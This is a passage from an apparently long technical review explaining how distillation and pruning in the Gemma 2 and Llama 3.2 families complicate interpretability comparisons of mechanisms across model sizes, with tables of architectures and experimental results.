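| Dimensions per head | 256 | 256 | 128 |
| Total attention width | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Feed-forward width ÷ stream width | 4 | 4 | 8 |
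| Attention scaling value | 256 | 256 | 144 |

The 27B model was trained on far more text than the two smaller models, but only about half as much per parameter. Embeddings make up 23% of the 2B model's parameters and only 4% of the 27B model's, so it is useful to leave them out of the parameter count. On that basis, the two smaller models had almost the same amount of training text per parameter.

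The 9B and 27B models have the same total attention width, but the 27B model divides it among twice as many heads, each half the size. Switching off one query head therefore removes 1/16 of a layer's attention at 9B and 1/32 at 27B. A job that one 256-dimension head does at 9B might take two 128-dimension heads at 27B. A study that counts heads could then report a bigger or more distributed circuit at 27B even if both models used the same algorithm.

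The feed-forward layers change even more, with the ratio of their width to the model's width doubling at 27B. (The Gemma Team lists feed-forward widths twice those in the configuration files, apparently because it adds together two parallel input matrices, but the ratio doubles by either count.) Feed-forward layers hold 78% of the parameters in each transformer layer at 9B and 90% at 27B. With the smaller models' ratio, the 27B model would have only about 15.5 billion parameters. The other 11.7 billion come from widening the feed-forward layers, since the 27B model has just four more transformer layers than the 9B. Comparing the two models therefore largely means comparing narrower and wider feed-forward layers, which is likely to matter for tasks that rely on stored facts.

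The last row concerns how attention scores are scaled. Attention usually divides the match between a query and a key by the square root of the head size. Hugging Face files for the 2B and 9B models follow that rule, with a value of 256. For 27B, the Hugging Face file for a derived model and the file for a compressed copy both give 144, which is the stream width divided by the number of heads (4,608 ÷ 32). This makes the scores about 6% smaller than the usual rule would.

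This is unlikely to have changed what the model learned, because training can make up for a constant factor by enlarging the queries or keys. Software that applies the wrong value to a finished model is a greater danger, and this has happened at both sizes. Hugging Face's file for the 9B model initially had 224, which made attention scores about 7% too large, until the page's maintainers accepted a correction that danielhanchen proposed in *9B*. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, had the opposite error until its developers added a special case for 27B in *gemma : more consistent attention scaling for v2 and v3*. A researcher who studies attention patterns across these sizes should check which version of the software produced them.

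### Google's experiments with distillation and attention

The Gemma Team trained models specifically to test distillation. A 2B model trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, while a 2B model distilled from a 7B teacher averaged 67.7. The team then measured the perplexity of smaller students. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

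| | 200M | 400M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 23 | 19 | 17 |
| Distilled from a 7B model | 21 | 17 | 15 |

Within either row, perplexity falls steadily with size. If Google had released these three sizes in the pattern of Gemma 2, with the two smaller models distilled and the largest trained from scratch, the published figures would be 21, 17 and 17, and a reader might conclude that scale stops helping after 400M. Distilling the 400M model lowered perplexity as much as making it two and a half times larger. Gemma 2's 27B model is a little under three times the size of its 9B model.

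Something similar may have happened in the real family, though less severely. Across all the benchmarks the Gemma Team reports for the base models, the average score is 48.7 for the 2B model, 64.9 for the 9B and 69.4 for the 27B. For each doubling of parameters, the average rises by about 8.9 points between 2B and 9B but only 2.9 between 9B and 27B. Distillation is only one possible reason for this flattening, because gains often shrink as scores approach the top of a test and the 27B model was trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

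Google's interpretation of how Gemma 2 2B compares with the first-generation Gemma 2B has the same weakness. The Gemma Team takes the newer model's much better performance on a similar token budget as confirmation that distillation works, but the second generation also had a deeper network, a different attention pattern and extra normalization. The 500-billion-token experiment is better evidence because it compares the two training methods at the same model size and token count.

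The Gemma Team compared two versions of its 9B model, one with MHA and one with GQA, which averaged 50.3 and 50.8 respectively on four benchmarks. In a separate test of shape, a deeper 9B network scored 52.0 and a wider one with the same number of parameters scored 50.8. GQA in Gemma 2 is a mild form of sharing, with two query heads per group instead of the eight in Llama 2 70B, so even a detailed study of the MHA and GQA versions would provide little evidence about stronger sharing.

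As with Meta's attention experiment, none of these scores can show whether the mechanisms changed. *A Implies B* (2024) trained three-layer transformers on simple logic problems until they were almost always right, and found that they combined processing the facts with writing the proof. Gemma 2 9B was less accurate, with about 83% correct on the version of the task it received, yet it used separate groups of heads for separate steps. Two models with identical scores could differ just as much, so the scores of 50.3 and 50.8 leave open whether GQA changed the mechanisms.

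### Why interpretability researchers chose Gemma 2

The family's popularity owes a great deal to a set of tools that Google released along with the 2B model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 and published them for anyone to use. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a long list of numbers $\mathbf{f}$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

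$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Training penalizes the error in $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the number of nonzero entries. Each entry corresponds to one direction in the model's activations, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something recognizable, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

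Training a full set of these autoencoders is beyond most university groups. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3 took, and stored about 20 pebibytes (22,000 terabytes) of activations. They released more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million directions. They also found that autoencoders trained on the 9B base model work almost as well on its instruction-tuned version, so the collection is also useful for studying chat models.

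However, Gemma Scope covers the three sizes unevenly. At 2B and 9B, it includes every layer, with separate autoencoders for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. At 27B, it includes only the residual stream at three of the 46 layers. This encourages researchers to study the two distilled sizes. Comparing those two is fairer than including 27B, but general conclusions about language models drawn from Gemma Scope are based mostly on distilled ones.

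All three sizes can be compared at one matched depth. Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 131,000 directions, on 8 billion tokens each, near the middle of every model (layer 12 of the 2B, layer 20 of the 9B and layer 22 of the 27B). The match is imperfect because these autoencoders have 57 directions per residual stream dimension at 2B but 28 at 27B, and autoencoders with more directions tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones. A concept could therefore look more finely divided in the 2B model because of the autoencoder rather than the model itself.

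Researchers still use Gemma 2, although Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, which, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), covers every size of Gemma 3. In September 2026, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* surveyed all 208 attention heads of Gemma 2 2B and identified a very clear induction head in layer 15. But the paper could not check its survey against an independent account, as it had for GPT-2, because no catalog of circuits exists for Gemma.

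### Studies that compare mechanisms across the three sizes

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) asked how models remember which things belong together. A model that reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and is asked what Tim loves could look up the fourth clause by position, look for the clause containing "Tim", or follow a pointer to "tea" that it had already retrieved.

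The researchers separated these possibilities by patching. They ran the model on a second list, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the residual stream at the final token into the run on the first list. If the copied information is a position, the model should answer "jam", the item in the second clause of the first list. If it is the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it is a pointer to the answer, the model should answer "pie".

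When the list had 20 pairs or triplets, Gemma 2 2B relied on position mainly at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position alone explained only about 20% of its answers, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same kind of mixture of mechanisms in instruction-tuned Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B, four sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3.1.

The conclusion that the sizes are alike holds up well. The differences between the models strengthen it, and the method reads the residual stream without counting attention heads. Treating agreement within Gemma 2 as three independent confirmations is the weak step, because the 27B model may have taught the other two, but the matching results in Qwen and Llama largely resolve that concern. The study could not support a claim about how the balance among the three mechanisms shifts with scale if that claim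 relied on comparing the 9B and 27B models.

*A Implies B* does draw a conclusion of that kind. Each problem gives two rules and three facts, for instance that P or Q implies R, S implies T, P and S are true, and Q is false. The model has to write a short proof of whether R is true. The researchers examined the model just before it writes the first token, which should be "P". They changed the question from R to T and patched activations from the altered prompt into the original run, one attention head at a time, to see which heads shifted the answer toward "S".

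They found heads in Gemma 2 9B that locate the relevant rule, heads that move it to the end of the prompt, heads that process the facts and heads that choose the answer. The same four groups appeared in Gemma 2 27B and in Mistral 7B, a model from a different company. This part of the result is strong because, like the finding in *Mixing Mechanisms*, it holds across large differences in training and design.

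The 27B model also had heads that respond to the logical operator ("and" or "or"), which seemed to be absent or unimportant at 9B, and its circuit was slightly more parallel. The researchers suggest that the additional components help explain the larger model's better proofs, and that only some mechanistic findings generalize across scales. Scale is a weak explanation here, mainly because the two models did different tasks. To make the problem easier for the smaller models, the researchers gave the 9B model only "or" problems, while the 27B model received both kinds. If every problem contains "or", a model can solve them without checking the operator, so an experiment is unlikely to find heads that check it.

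The circuit may look more parallel at 27B because that model has twice as many heads per layer, each half the size, so work that one head did at 9B might be split between two heads working in parallel. Distillation could also contribute, and the researchers had only enough computing power to analyze part of the 27B model. The first test would be to run the 27B model on "or" problems alone. If the operator heads lose their importance, the difference came from the task. If they remain important, training and architecture are still possible explanations alongside scale.

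Comparing the 2B and 9B models is much safer. Both learned from a teacher model, and they have the same head size and feed-forward ratio and almost the same number of training tokens per non-embedding parameter. *Racing Thoughts* (2024), a study of why models misread words whose meaning depends on context, worked mainly with the 9B model and then repeated its main experiments on the instruction-tuned 2B model, using words with several meanings. The overall pattern was the same, and in both models the critical window for interpreting the word ended near the middle of the network, around layer 20 of 42 in the 9B model. The comparison is still limited because the 9B model has 16 more layers and saw four times as much text in total, and because the sizes span only a 3.5-fold range.

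Some comparisons include both Gemma 2 and first-generation Gemma models. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) studied subject-verb agreement and found a key attention head that carries whether the subject is singular or plural in the first-generation 2B and 7B models and in Gemma 2 2B, for both English and Spanish. A mechanism that persists across changes in architecture and training objective is probably quite robust, though agreement is a basic skill that any competent model needs.

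Other internal measures also vary between generations. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) estimated the size of the selected set of context items that a model needs for retrieval, at a stricter and a looser tolerance. The estimates were 226 and 206 for the first-generation Gemma 7B, and 12 and 7 for Gemma 2 9B, so two models of similar size differed by a factor of 19 to 29. A researcher who added the older 7B model to fill the gap between 2B and 9B could introduce a difference far larger than any effect of scale.

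## What learning from a teacher changes inside a small model

Distillation can explain a difference in mechanism between Gemma 2's sizes only if it changes how a small model works, not just its scores. Recent experiments only partly settle whether it does, because the best-controlled ones mostly measure behavior, and those that examine mechanisms have weaker controls.

### Students with and without a teacher, on the same trillion tokens

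A teacher has usually trained on more text than its student, so some of what distillation seems to add may just be the benefit of that extra text. Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025), in *Distilled Pretraining*, removed this advantage. They trained an 8B teacher on 1 trillion tokens and then trained 1B students on the same trillion, with and without the teacher. The distilled students minimized a mixture of the two losses from the tea-and-coffee example:

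$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{next token}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{distill}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher counts. Gemma 2's recipe corresponds to $\alpha = 1$.

Distillation still raised the student's average across 14 standard benchmark scores, from 32.8 without a teacher to 34.1. The largest gains, about four points each, were on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and SQuAD (questions answered with a phrase from a given passage).

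Goyal and colleagues trained separate students on increasing amounts of text and got a different result on two tests of how well a model uses its context. The advantage of distillation shrank as the data grew, and at 1 trillion tokens the distilled students did worse than models trained without distillation. One test was needle-in-a-haystack, in which the model has to find a few relevant facts scattered through a long, irrelevant text. The other was counterfactual question answering, in which a passage contradicts common knowledge and the model has to answer from the passage instead of from what it has memorized.

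The paper describes this as harm to in-context learning, which is broader than the evidence supports. The distilled student kept its lead on ordinary reading comprehension, including SQuAD, which also rewards copying from a passage. It fell behind when distracting text or a conflicting memory made the right token harder to pick out.

### Why soft labels help with open questions and blur copying

Goyal and colleagues explain the pattern with a toy language in which the next token depends only on the current one. A table $\pi$ then describes the whole language, and row $i$ gives the probability that each token follows token $i$. A student without a teacher has to estimate that row by counting. If token $i$ has occurred $n_i$ times and $p$ different tokens can follow it, the expected total error across the row is

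$$\mathbb{E}\sum_j |\hat\pi_{ij}-\pi_{ij}| \;\le\; \sum_j \sqrt{\frac{\pi_{ij}(1-\pi_{ij})}{n_i}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{p}{n_i}}.$$

Without a teacher, a model needs about $p/\epsilon^2$ occurrences to bring the total error in a row with $p$ possible continuations down to $\epsilon$. For 50 continuations and an error of 0.1, that is about 5,000 occurrences. With a perfect teacher, one occurrence is enough, because the teacher supplies the whole row at once.

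If only one continuation is possible, $\pi_{ij}$ is 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. The middle expression is then zero, so a single occurrence is enough with or without a teacher. Soft labels (the teacher's probabilities for every token) therefore help after "I work at", which many words could follow, but not after "2 + 3 =".

Goyal and colleagues also found a benefit from distillation in real models when they used Llama-3.1-8B to teach 1B students on 125 billion tokens. Students trained with and without the teacher both solved about 3% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt. Given 16 attempts, the more heavily distilled student solved 27.0% and the one trained without a teacher solved 23.4%. A student trained without a teacher on twice as much text also reached 27.0%. Distillation had spread probability over more of the plausible answers, so measurements based on output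 probabilities may shift even when a model's top answer doesn't.

To study copying, the researchers added trigger tokens to the toy language. Within one sequence, the same token always follows a given trigger, but that token changes from sequence to sequence. If "#" is a trigger, "k" might follow it throughout one sequence and "r" throughout the next. The model can't predict the token from average frequencies, so it has to find the earlier "#" and copy what came after it, which is what an induction head does.

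For this task, real text sets a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. A perfect teacher would give the same targets, but a real one leaves some probability on wrong tokens. Suppose the student gives the correct token 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.9 (invented numbers). Next-token training pushes the student up by 0.4, the gap between its probability and the target. If the teacher's distribution has weight $\alpha = 0.5$, the combined target is 0.95 and the push is 0.35. With $\alpha = 1$, the target is 0.9 and the push is 0.3. The distilled student's target stays below 1 however long training lasts.

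Goyal and colleagues tested distillation in transformers with two to four layers and a 64-token vocabulary. Distilled students learned the uncertain rows faster and the predictable rows at about the same rate, but copied less accurately after triggers.

The settings of this test probably exaggerate the harm. The researchers used a temperature of 2, meaning that they divided the teacher's scores by 2 before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities more even. Their formula divides only the teacher's scores. If their code follows the formula, then when the teacher gives 99% to the correct token and spreads the rest evenly, the student is trained to give that token only 56%. The 1B students trained at a temperature of 1, which leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged.

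A change to training at 1B better supports the idea that soft labels interfere with copying where the teacher is most certain. The researchers dropped the distillation loss on the 15% of tokens with the highest teacher certainty and used only the real next token there. The student's scores on the needle and counterfactual tests partly recovered, while its average on standard benchmarks barely changed, from 34.1 to 34.0. Dropping the loss on 30% of tokens helped on only one of the two tests and lowered the benchmark average to 33.5.

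The 1B students' scores fit the idea that distillation weakens induction heads, but nobody looked at the attention heads in those students, so the direct evidence comes from the toy models.

### When the teacher has seen more text

The deficit at 1B appeared only when teacher and student had trained on the same amount of text. Distilled students trained on 125 or 500 billion tokens could benefit from a teacher trained on 1 trillion. A teacher trained on more text may have learned more kinds of copying and may produce sharper probabilities for the student to learn from. Distillation can then improve copying instead of harming it.

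In commercial families, the teacher has probably trained on more tokens than its students. Gemma 2's 27B model trained on 6.5 times as many tokens as the 2B model and 1.6 times as many as the 9B. If it taught them both, Goyal and colleagues' evidence suggests that they might copy better than they would have without a teacher. A researcher who finds weak induction heads in Gemma 2 2B therefore can't assume that distillation is the cause.

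The prediction could be wrong in either direction. The toy teacher had trained on twice as many sequences as its students, and the students still got worse at copying, possibly because of the high temperature. Gemma 2's students also never trained directly on the real next token, so they had no other signal to correct a blurred target.

### Facts the teacher is unsure about

He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, found that a teacher's effect also depends on when in training the student starts learning from it. They used OLMo-2, a family whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. One set of 1B students started from random weights and trained for 100 billion tokens. Another started from a 1B checkpoint that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and continued for 60 billion more. The second setup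 imitates mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers use a smaller, carefully chosen dataset. Both sets trained on the same mixture of text, so a difference between them can't come from the choice of text.

The teachers were instruction-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1B, 7B and 13B parameters. For students starting from random weights, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training, distillation still improved reasoning, but no distillation setting matched ordinary training for factual recall. The table gives results for students after mid-training, with the 7B teacher and $\alpha = 0.5$.

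| | Next-token training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, average of six tests | 26.1 | 36.1 |
| Open-ended factual recall, average of three tests | 30.3 | 29.0 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 43.6 | 49.5 |

The distilled student's loss in recall was small compared with its gain in reasoning. It produced slightly fewer facts unprompted than the other student but chose the right answer from a list more often, so whether it "knows less" depends on the test.

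He and colleagues explain the loss through the teacher's entropy, a measure of how widely the teacher spreads its probability at a given position:

$$H = -\sum_x P_T(x)\log P_T(x).$$

When factual questions were sorted into fifths by the teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer, ordinary pretraining had taught the student 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy fifth and only 5% in the highest. So a student entering mid-training has already learned most of the facts its teacher predicts with confidence. The facts it has yet to learn are mostly ones where the teacher's predictions are too uncertain to help much.

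Distillation then weakens the lesson from the text itself. If the student gives the correct token probability $p_S$ and the teacher gives it $p_T$, the push toward that token is

$$\text{next token: } 1-p_S, \qquad \text{mixture: } (1-\alpha)+\alpha p_T-p_S.$$

For an obscure fact with $p_S = 0.01$ and $p_T = 0.05$, next-token training pushes with a strength of 0.99. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the push falls to 0.515, close to the halving that He and colleagues measured for the most uncertain facts. At $\alpha = 1$ it would be 0.04, so a student trained the way Gemma 2's students were would learn almost nothing about this fact from seeing it in the text.

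This account seems to conflict with the one for copying. Goyal and colleagues removed the teacher where it was most certain, while a study by He and colleagues got its best results by keeping the teacher only for the 20% of tokens where it was most certain. The teacher's probabilities can be spread out (high entropy) for two reasons, and separating them resolves most of the conflict. Many words are correct after "I work at", so the spread is useful information, but only one answer is correct after "The capital of Burkina Faso is", so a spread there means that the teacher hasn't learned it.

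When He and colleagues tried the other group's method in mid-training, the reasoning score fell to 32.2 and the recall score to 28.6, both lower than with ordinary distillation. They did not run the needle or counterfactual tests, so their results don't show that the method fails to protect copying.

The distilled student's recall deficit also disappeared after post-training. The researchers gave both students the same instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, with no further distillation. Average recall fell to 27.5 in the ordinary student and 27.4 in the distilled one, because the ordinary student lost more. A comparison of chat models might therefore miss a difference between the base models.

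He and colleagues saw the same general pattern with a 360M student from another open family, SmolLM2. However, they used only instruction-tuned teachers, while developers have often used base models. They also measured the students' answers rather than their circuits. They suspect, but did not test, that the trade-off also arises late in ordinary pretraining, when a student has already learned the easy facts. That would matter for models distilled over trillions of tokens.

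### The same teacher affects each size differently

Lu and Liu (2026) give a reason for some caution when comparing two distilled sizes with each other, such as Gemma 2's 2B and 9B models. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, they trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four sizes (0.7B to 8B) and six token budgets (10 to 300 billion), and used each to teach a 1.7B student on 50 billion tokens.

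Past a certain point, stronger teachers helped the student less. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B model raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, the 3.8B by 3.5% and the 8B by 2.8%. The 8B teacher helped more when trained on 30 billion tokens than on 300 billion. These gains are relative to an average accuracy of about 40%, so the largest is less than two percentage points. Lu and Liu also picked the best of six values of $\alpha$ for each teacher and type of test, which tends to exaggerate small gains, but they report the same findings with one value per teacher.

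A teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed still lowered the student's perplexity by 1.0% on text like the training data and by 3.5% on other text. Training on soft labels therefore has an effect even when the teacher is no bigger or better trained than the student.

The most useful result for interpretability comes from a second experiment, in which teachers and students all trained on 50 billion tokens. The 8B teacher lowered perplexity on text like the training data by 2.8% for a 0.7B student, 3.9% at 1.7B, 2.8% at 3.8B and 0.8% at 8B. Even if one teacher taught every model in a family, then, the teaching would not have the same effect at every size. If Gemma 2's 27B model was the teacher, it was about ten times the size of the smaller student and three times the size of the larger one.

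Lu and Liu measured perplexity and benchmark scores, so we don't know how much, if at all, circuits change along with them. Still, a modest difference between two distilled models could come from how well each was matched to its teacher.

### Students that rely on fewer components

Haskins and Adams (2025) looked directly inside distilled models in *Distilled Circuits*. Their main pair was a teacher, GPT-2 (12 layers, 124M parameters), and its student, DistilGPT2 (6 layers, 82M). The task was to continue a sequence of numbers embedded in short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They measured performance as the model's score for the correct next number minus its score for the last number given. They ablated a component by replacing its output with its average output over prompts with scrambled numbers.

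Most of the important heads in GPT-2 had a recognizable counterpart in DistilGPT2, and DistilGPT2 depended on each counterpart much more than GPT-2 did on the original. The table gives the change in performance after removing one head.

| What the head does | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the numbers in the text | −33% | −88% |
| Moves them to the end of the prompt | −42% | −73% |
| Works out the next number | −35% | −78% |
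| Attends to repeated items | −28% | no counterpart |

Haskins and Adams conclude that distillation compresses a teacher's circuit, leaving the student with fewer spare components. In two other pairs, they also found that the student relied more on single components than its teacher did. One was BERT, an older Google model that reads text in both directions, and its student DistilBERT. The other was Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron-4B, which NVIDIA made by removing half of Llama's layers and then distilling on 94 billion tokens.

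| | Average drop per component, teacher | Average drop per component, student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | 3.06% | 12.24% | 4.0 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.26% | 16.89% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron-4B | 0.84% | 2.20% | 2.6 |

Part of this gap arises because each student has half as many layers as its teacher, and so half as many components. Dividing the same total loss among half as many components would double the average, even with no change in how the components share the work. Only the part of each ratio above 2 needs another explanation, and that part is modest for two of the pairs.

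Percentages of components have the same problem. In the Llama pair, 0.95% of the teacher's components and 2.27% of the student's each cut performance on the number task by more than 10% when removed on their own. The teacher has 1,056 heads and feed-forward layers and the student has 528, so these percentages are 10 components and 12. For short factual questions, the counts are 7 and 10. The difference is clearer at a stricter threshold. Two components in the teacher and eight in the student each caused a drop of at least 20% on the number task, and the student's six additional components are all in its last three layers.

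The larger weakness is that none of the comparisons includes a control model of the student's size trained without a teacher. A 6-layer GPT-2 trained from scratch on the same text might depend on single heads as heavily as DistilGPT2 does, in which case small size would explain the result rather than distillation. With Minitron, pruning is a third possible cause. Separating its effect from that of distillation would require a control with the same layers removed and the same amount of ordinary next-token training afterward.

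A researcher may want to compare concentration across sizes, but these experiments can't show how much of it comes from distillation and how much from small size.

Haskins and Adams also examined the names task from the John and Mary example. The head that attends to the previous token looked almost the same in student and teacher. The student's induction head and the head that copies the name to the output had the right general pattern, but their attention was much weaker than in the teacher. That fits with Goyal and colleagues' account of copying. However, DistilGPT2 can't do the task (it slightly prefers the wrong name), and with only six layers it has less room to chain heads together, so its weak induction could result from its size as easily as from its training.

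### A lineage effect that did not appear

The best evidence against a general effect of distillation concerns how models represent truth. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) studied 14 models from six families, all under 4B parameters, using pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, one true and one false. The pairs cover 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's native language or a country's continent.

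For each of 33 kinds of fact, Vicidomini recorded the residual stream at the closing period of paired true and false sentences, then subtracted the false sentence's activations from the true one's. The main direction of these differences served as the truth direction. The angles between the 33 directions show how the model arranges different kinds of truth. Researchers can compare these angles even between models with different widths, which can't share a direction.

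The maps were positively correlated in all 91 pairs of models. Some disagreement comes from noise, so Vicidomini divided each correlation by $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ measure how well each model's map repeats when built from different sentences. The average corrected correlation was 0.80, counting only facts that both models knew reasonably well.

Vicidomini suspected that the maps agree because many small models were distilled from larger ones, and registered that prediction before testing it. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2's 1B and 3B models learned from a teacher, the Llama models after pruning. OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B were trained from scratch, so if distillation produced the shared map, those two should have agreed less with the other models.

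| | Training | Average agreement with the other 13 models | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | from scratch | 0.817 | 5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | from scratch | 0.804 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | pruned and distilled | 0.789 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | distilled | 0.779 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | pruned and distilled | 0.761 | 13 |

Contrary to the prediction, both models trained from scratch ranked above all three distilled ones. The gaps are too small to show that training from scratch strengthens the shared map, but they give no sign of the expected effect. OLMo-2-1B's rank is less certain than that of the other model trained from scratch, because its recall was good enough on only 13 of the 33 kinds of fact.

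Lineage could still matter. Gemma and Llama had different teachers, so the test examined whether being distilled makes models alike, not whether sharing a teacher does. Models agreed more closely within families (0.86) than across them (0.79). Family members often share data and a tokenizer, and sometimes a teacher, and the study can't separate their effects.

TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-1B make a closer comparison because they have similar architectures and sizes (1.1 and 1.24 billion parameters). In both models, a linear probe using the full residual stream ranked a true statement above a false one 83.1% of the time. Vicidomini concludes that distillation left no measurable trace on this property. That is a fair reading of the probe score, but the comparison doesn't isolate distillation as fully as the paper suggests, because the two models also trained on different text and only one was pruned.

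Another result in the same paper shows that two models with equal probe scores can process truth information differently. The feed-forward layers in these models contain a gate, which controls how much of each feature passes through. Vicidomini held the gate constant across true and false sentences in three layers, then measured how well a single direction separated true sentences from false ones. The score rose by 0.113 in TinyLlama and by 0.028 in Llama-3.2-1B. The difference could be due to the text, the pruning, the teacher or chance.

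### Which measurements are exposed

Copying from context is the clearest example of how distillation can distort comparisons across model sizes, and the direction of the error depends on the teacher. When a family's small models are distilled and its large model is trained from scratch, a teacher with no more data than its students could make copying look more dependent on scale than it is, while a teacher with much more data could hide a real improvement with size. This problem affects induction scores and tasks where the context contradicts what the model has memorized. It affects ordinary reading comprehension less, since the distilled students did well there.

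Distillation can weaken factual recall mainly in base models and for facts the teacher can barely recall. It could exaggerate the large model's advantage on open-ended questions and shrink it on multiple-choice ones. The measured loss is only about one point, too small to explain a big difference in recall between sizes.

Distillation may also distort comparisons of circuit concentration, but the evidence that it causes concentration is the weakest of the three, because the students in these experiments were also smaller and shallower than their teachers, and one had been pruned. A claim that large models spread a task over more components should not rest on a model family whose small models are distilled, and counting components as a percentage makes the problem worse.

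So far, no such effect has appeared in linear probes for truth or in how models arrange different kinds of truth. Gurnee and Tegmark used a similar kind of probe to find that larger models represent places and dates more accurately, so distillation may not affect that finding either, though nobody has compared matched students on it. Vicidomini's models all have fewer than 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether distillation affects comparisons between Gemma 2's 9B student and its 27B model, which was trained from scratch.

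## Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill: sizes that descend from other models

Gemma 2's two smaller models took their training signal from a larger model. The smallest Llama 3 models did too, and they also took their initial weights from a larger model. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models start from different kinds of parent model depending on their size. In both the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, a researcher who compares sizes is therefore also comparing models with different origins.

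### How Meta made the 1B and 3B models

Meta released Llama 3.2 1B and 3B in September 2024 for phones and other small devices. According to its announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta first pruned Llama 3.1 8B in a single pass, using structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a network instead of scattered individual weights. It then trained the pruned models to recover the lost performance, using the outputs of Llama 3.1 70B and the same 8B model as targets for each token.

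| | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.23B | 3.21B | 8.0B |
| Layers | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| Query heads in the whole model | 512 | 672 | 1,024 |
| Starting weights | cut from the 8B | cut from the 8B | random |
| Teachers in pretraining | 8B and 70B | 8B and 70B | none |

Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B* model card gives a token budget of up to 9 trillion for the small models. That figure excludes the text used to train the 8B model before Meta pruned it to make them. A pruned model's token budget is therefore hard to define, and plotting a property against tokens per parameter can be misleading for this family.

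The card also suggests that the larger teacher did not process all 9 trillion tokens. Meta lists about 86,000 GPU hours for generating the teachers' outputs. The 70B model needs roughly 140 billion operations per token, so even at the chips' peak 16-bit speed, it could process only a little over 2 trillion tokens in that time. The 8B teacher may have processed the rest, or the small models may have trained partly on ordinary next-token prediction, but Meta doesn't say how the tokens were divided.

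The inheritance is still detectable in the finished weights. Each hidden unit in these feed-forward layers has two sets of input weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran the same text through two models and paired up the hidden units that responded most alike, once for each set. The two pairings should match if one model inherited units from the other, and should be unrelated if the models started from separate random weights.

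For the first feed-forward layers of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, the test gave a value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰, whereas values for unrelated models are spread between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues also traced layers of the 3B model back to layers of the 8B. Meta seems to have kept 8,192 of the 8B's 14,336 hidden units in the first feed-forward layer, chosen from across the whole layer. Two OLMo models trained on the same data from different random weights showed no such link, so the test detects inherited weights, not similar training text.

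The same test links DistilGPT2 to GPT-2. Haskins and Adams found that most of GPT-2's important heads have a counterpart in DistilGPT2, but DistilGPT2 may have started with those heads instead of learning them from GPT-2's outputs.

Llama 3.2 also comes in 11B and 90B versions that accept images. Meta built them by adding image-processing layers to Llama 3.1 text models, and left the language weights unchanged while training the new layers. A researcher who includes the 11B model as a fourth size in a comparison across scale is probably measuring the 8B model's language layers a second time.

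### One training run at three sizes

Trott's comparison of Pythia models showed that chance affects which layer a mechanism ends up in. Suppose a researcher finds that one kind of head does a task at about 40% of the depth in Llama 1B, 3B and 8B. If Meta had trained the three models separately, this would be decent evidence that training tends to put the mechanism there. But the mechanism may have ended up there by chance when the 8B model was trained, and pruning may have kept it there in the 1B and 3B models. The researcher couldn't tell from the matching depths which explanation was right.

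Inheritance can also create a trend across sizes. Meta removed more of the network to make the 1B model than to make the 3B, so a mechanism that pruning damages could be weakest at 1B, stronger at 3B and intact at 8B. A mechanism that emerges with scale would be expected to show the same pattern. If pruning caused the trend, the curve would show how much of the parent model was kept, and would be little evidence of what a 1B model trained from scratch would learn.

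Up to 9 trillion tokens of further training could have changed a lot, so the three models are not simply copies of one model at different sizes. Zhu and colleagues show that hidden units still match, but a matched unit may now have a different function. Nobody has measured how much of the 8B model's circuitry survives in the smaller two. Until someone does, it is safer to treat the three models as closer to one training run than to three separate ones.

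### A study that discounts its Llama ladder

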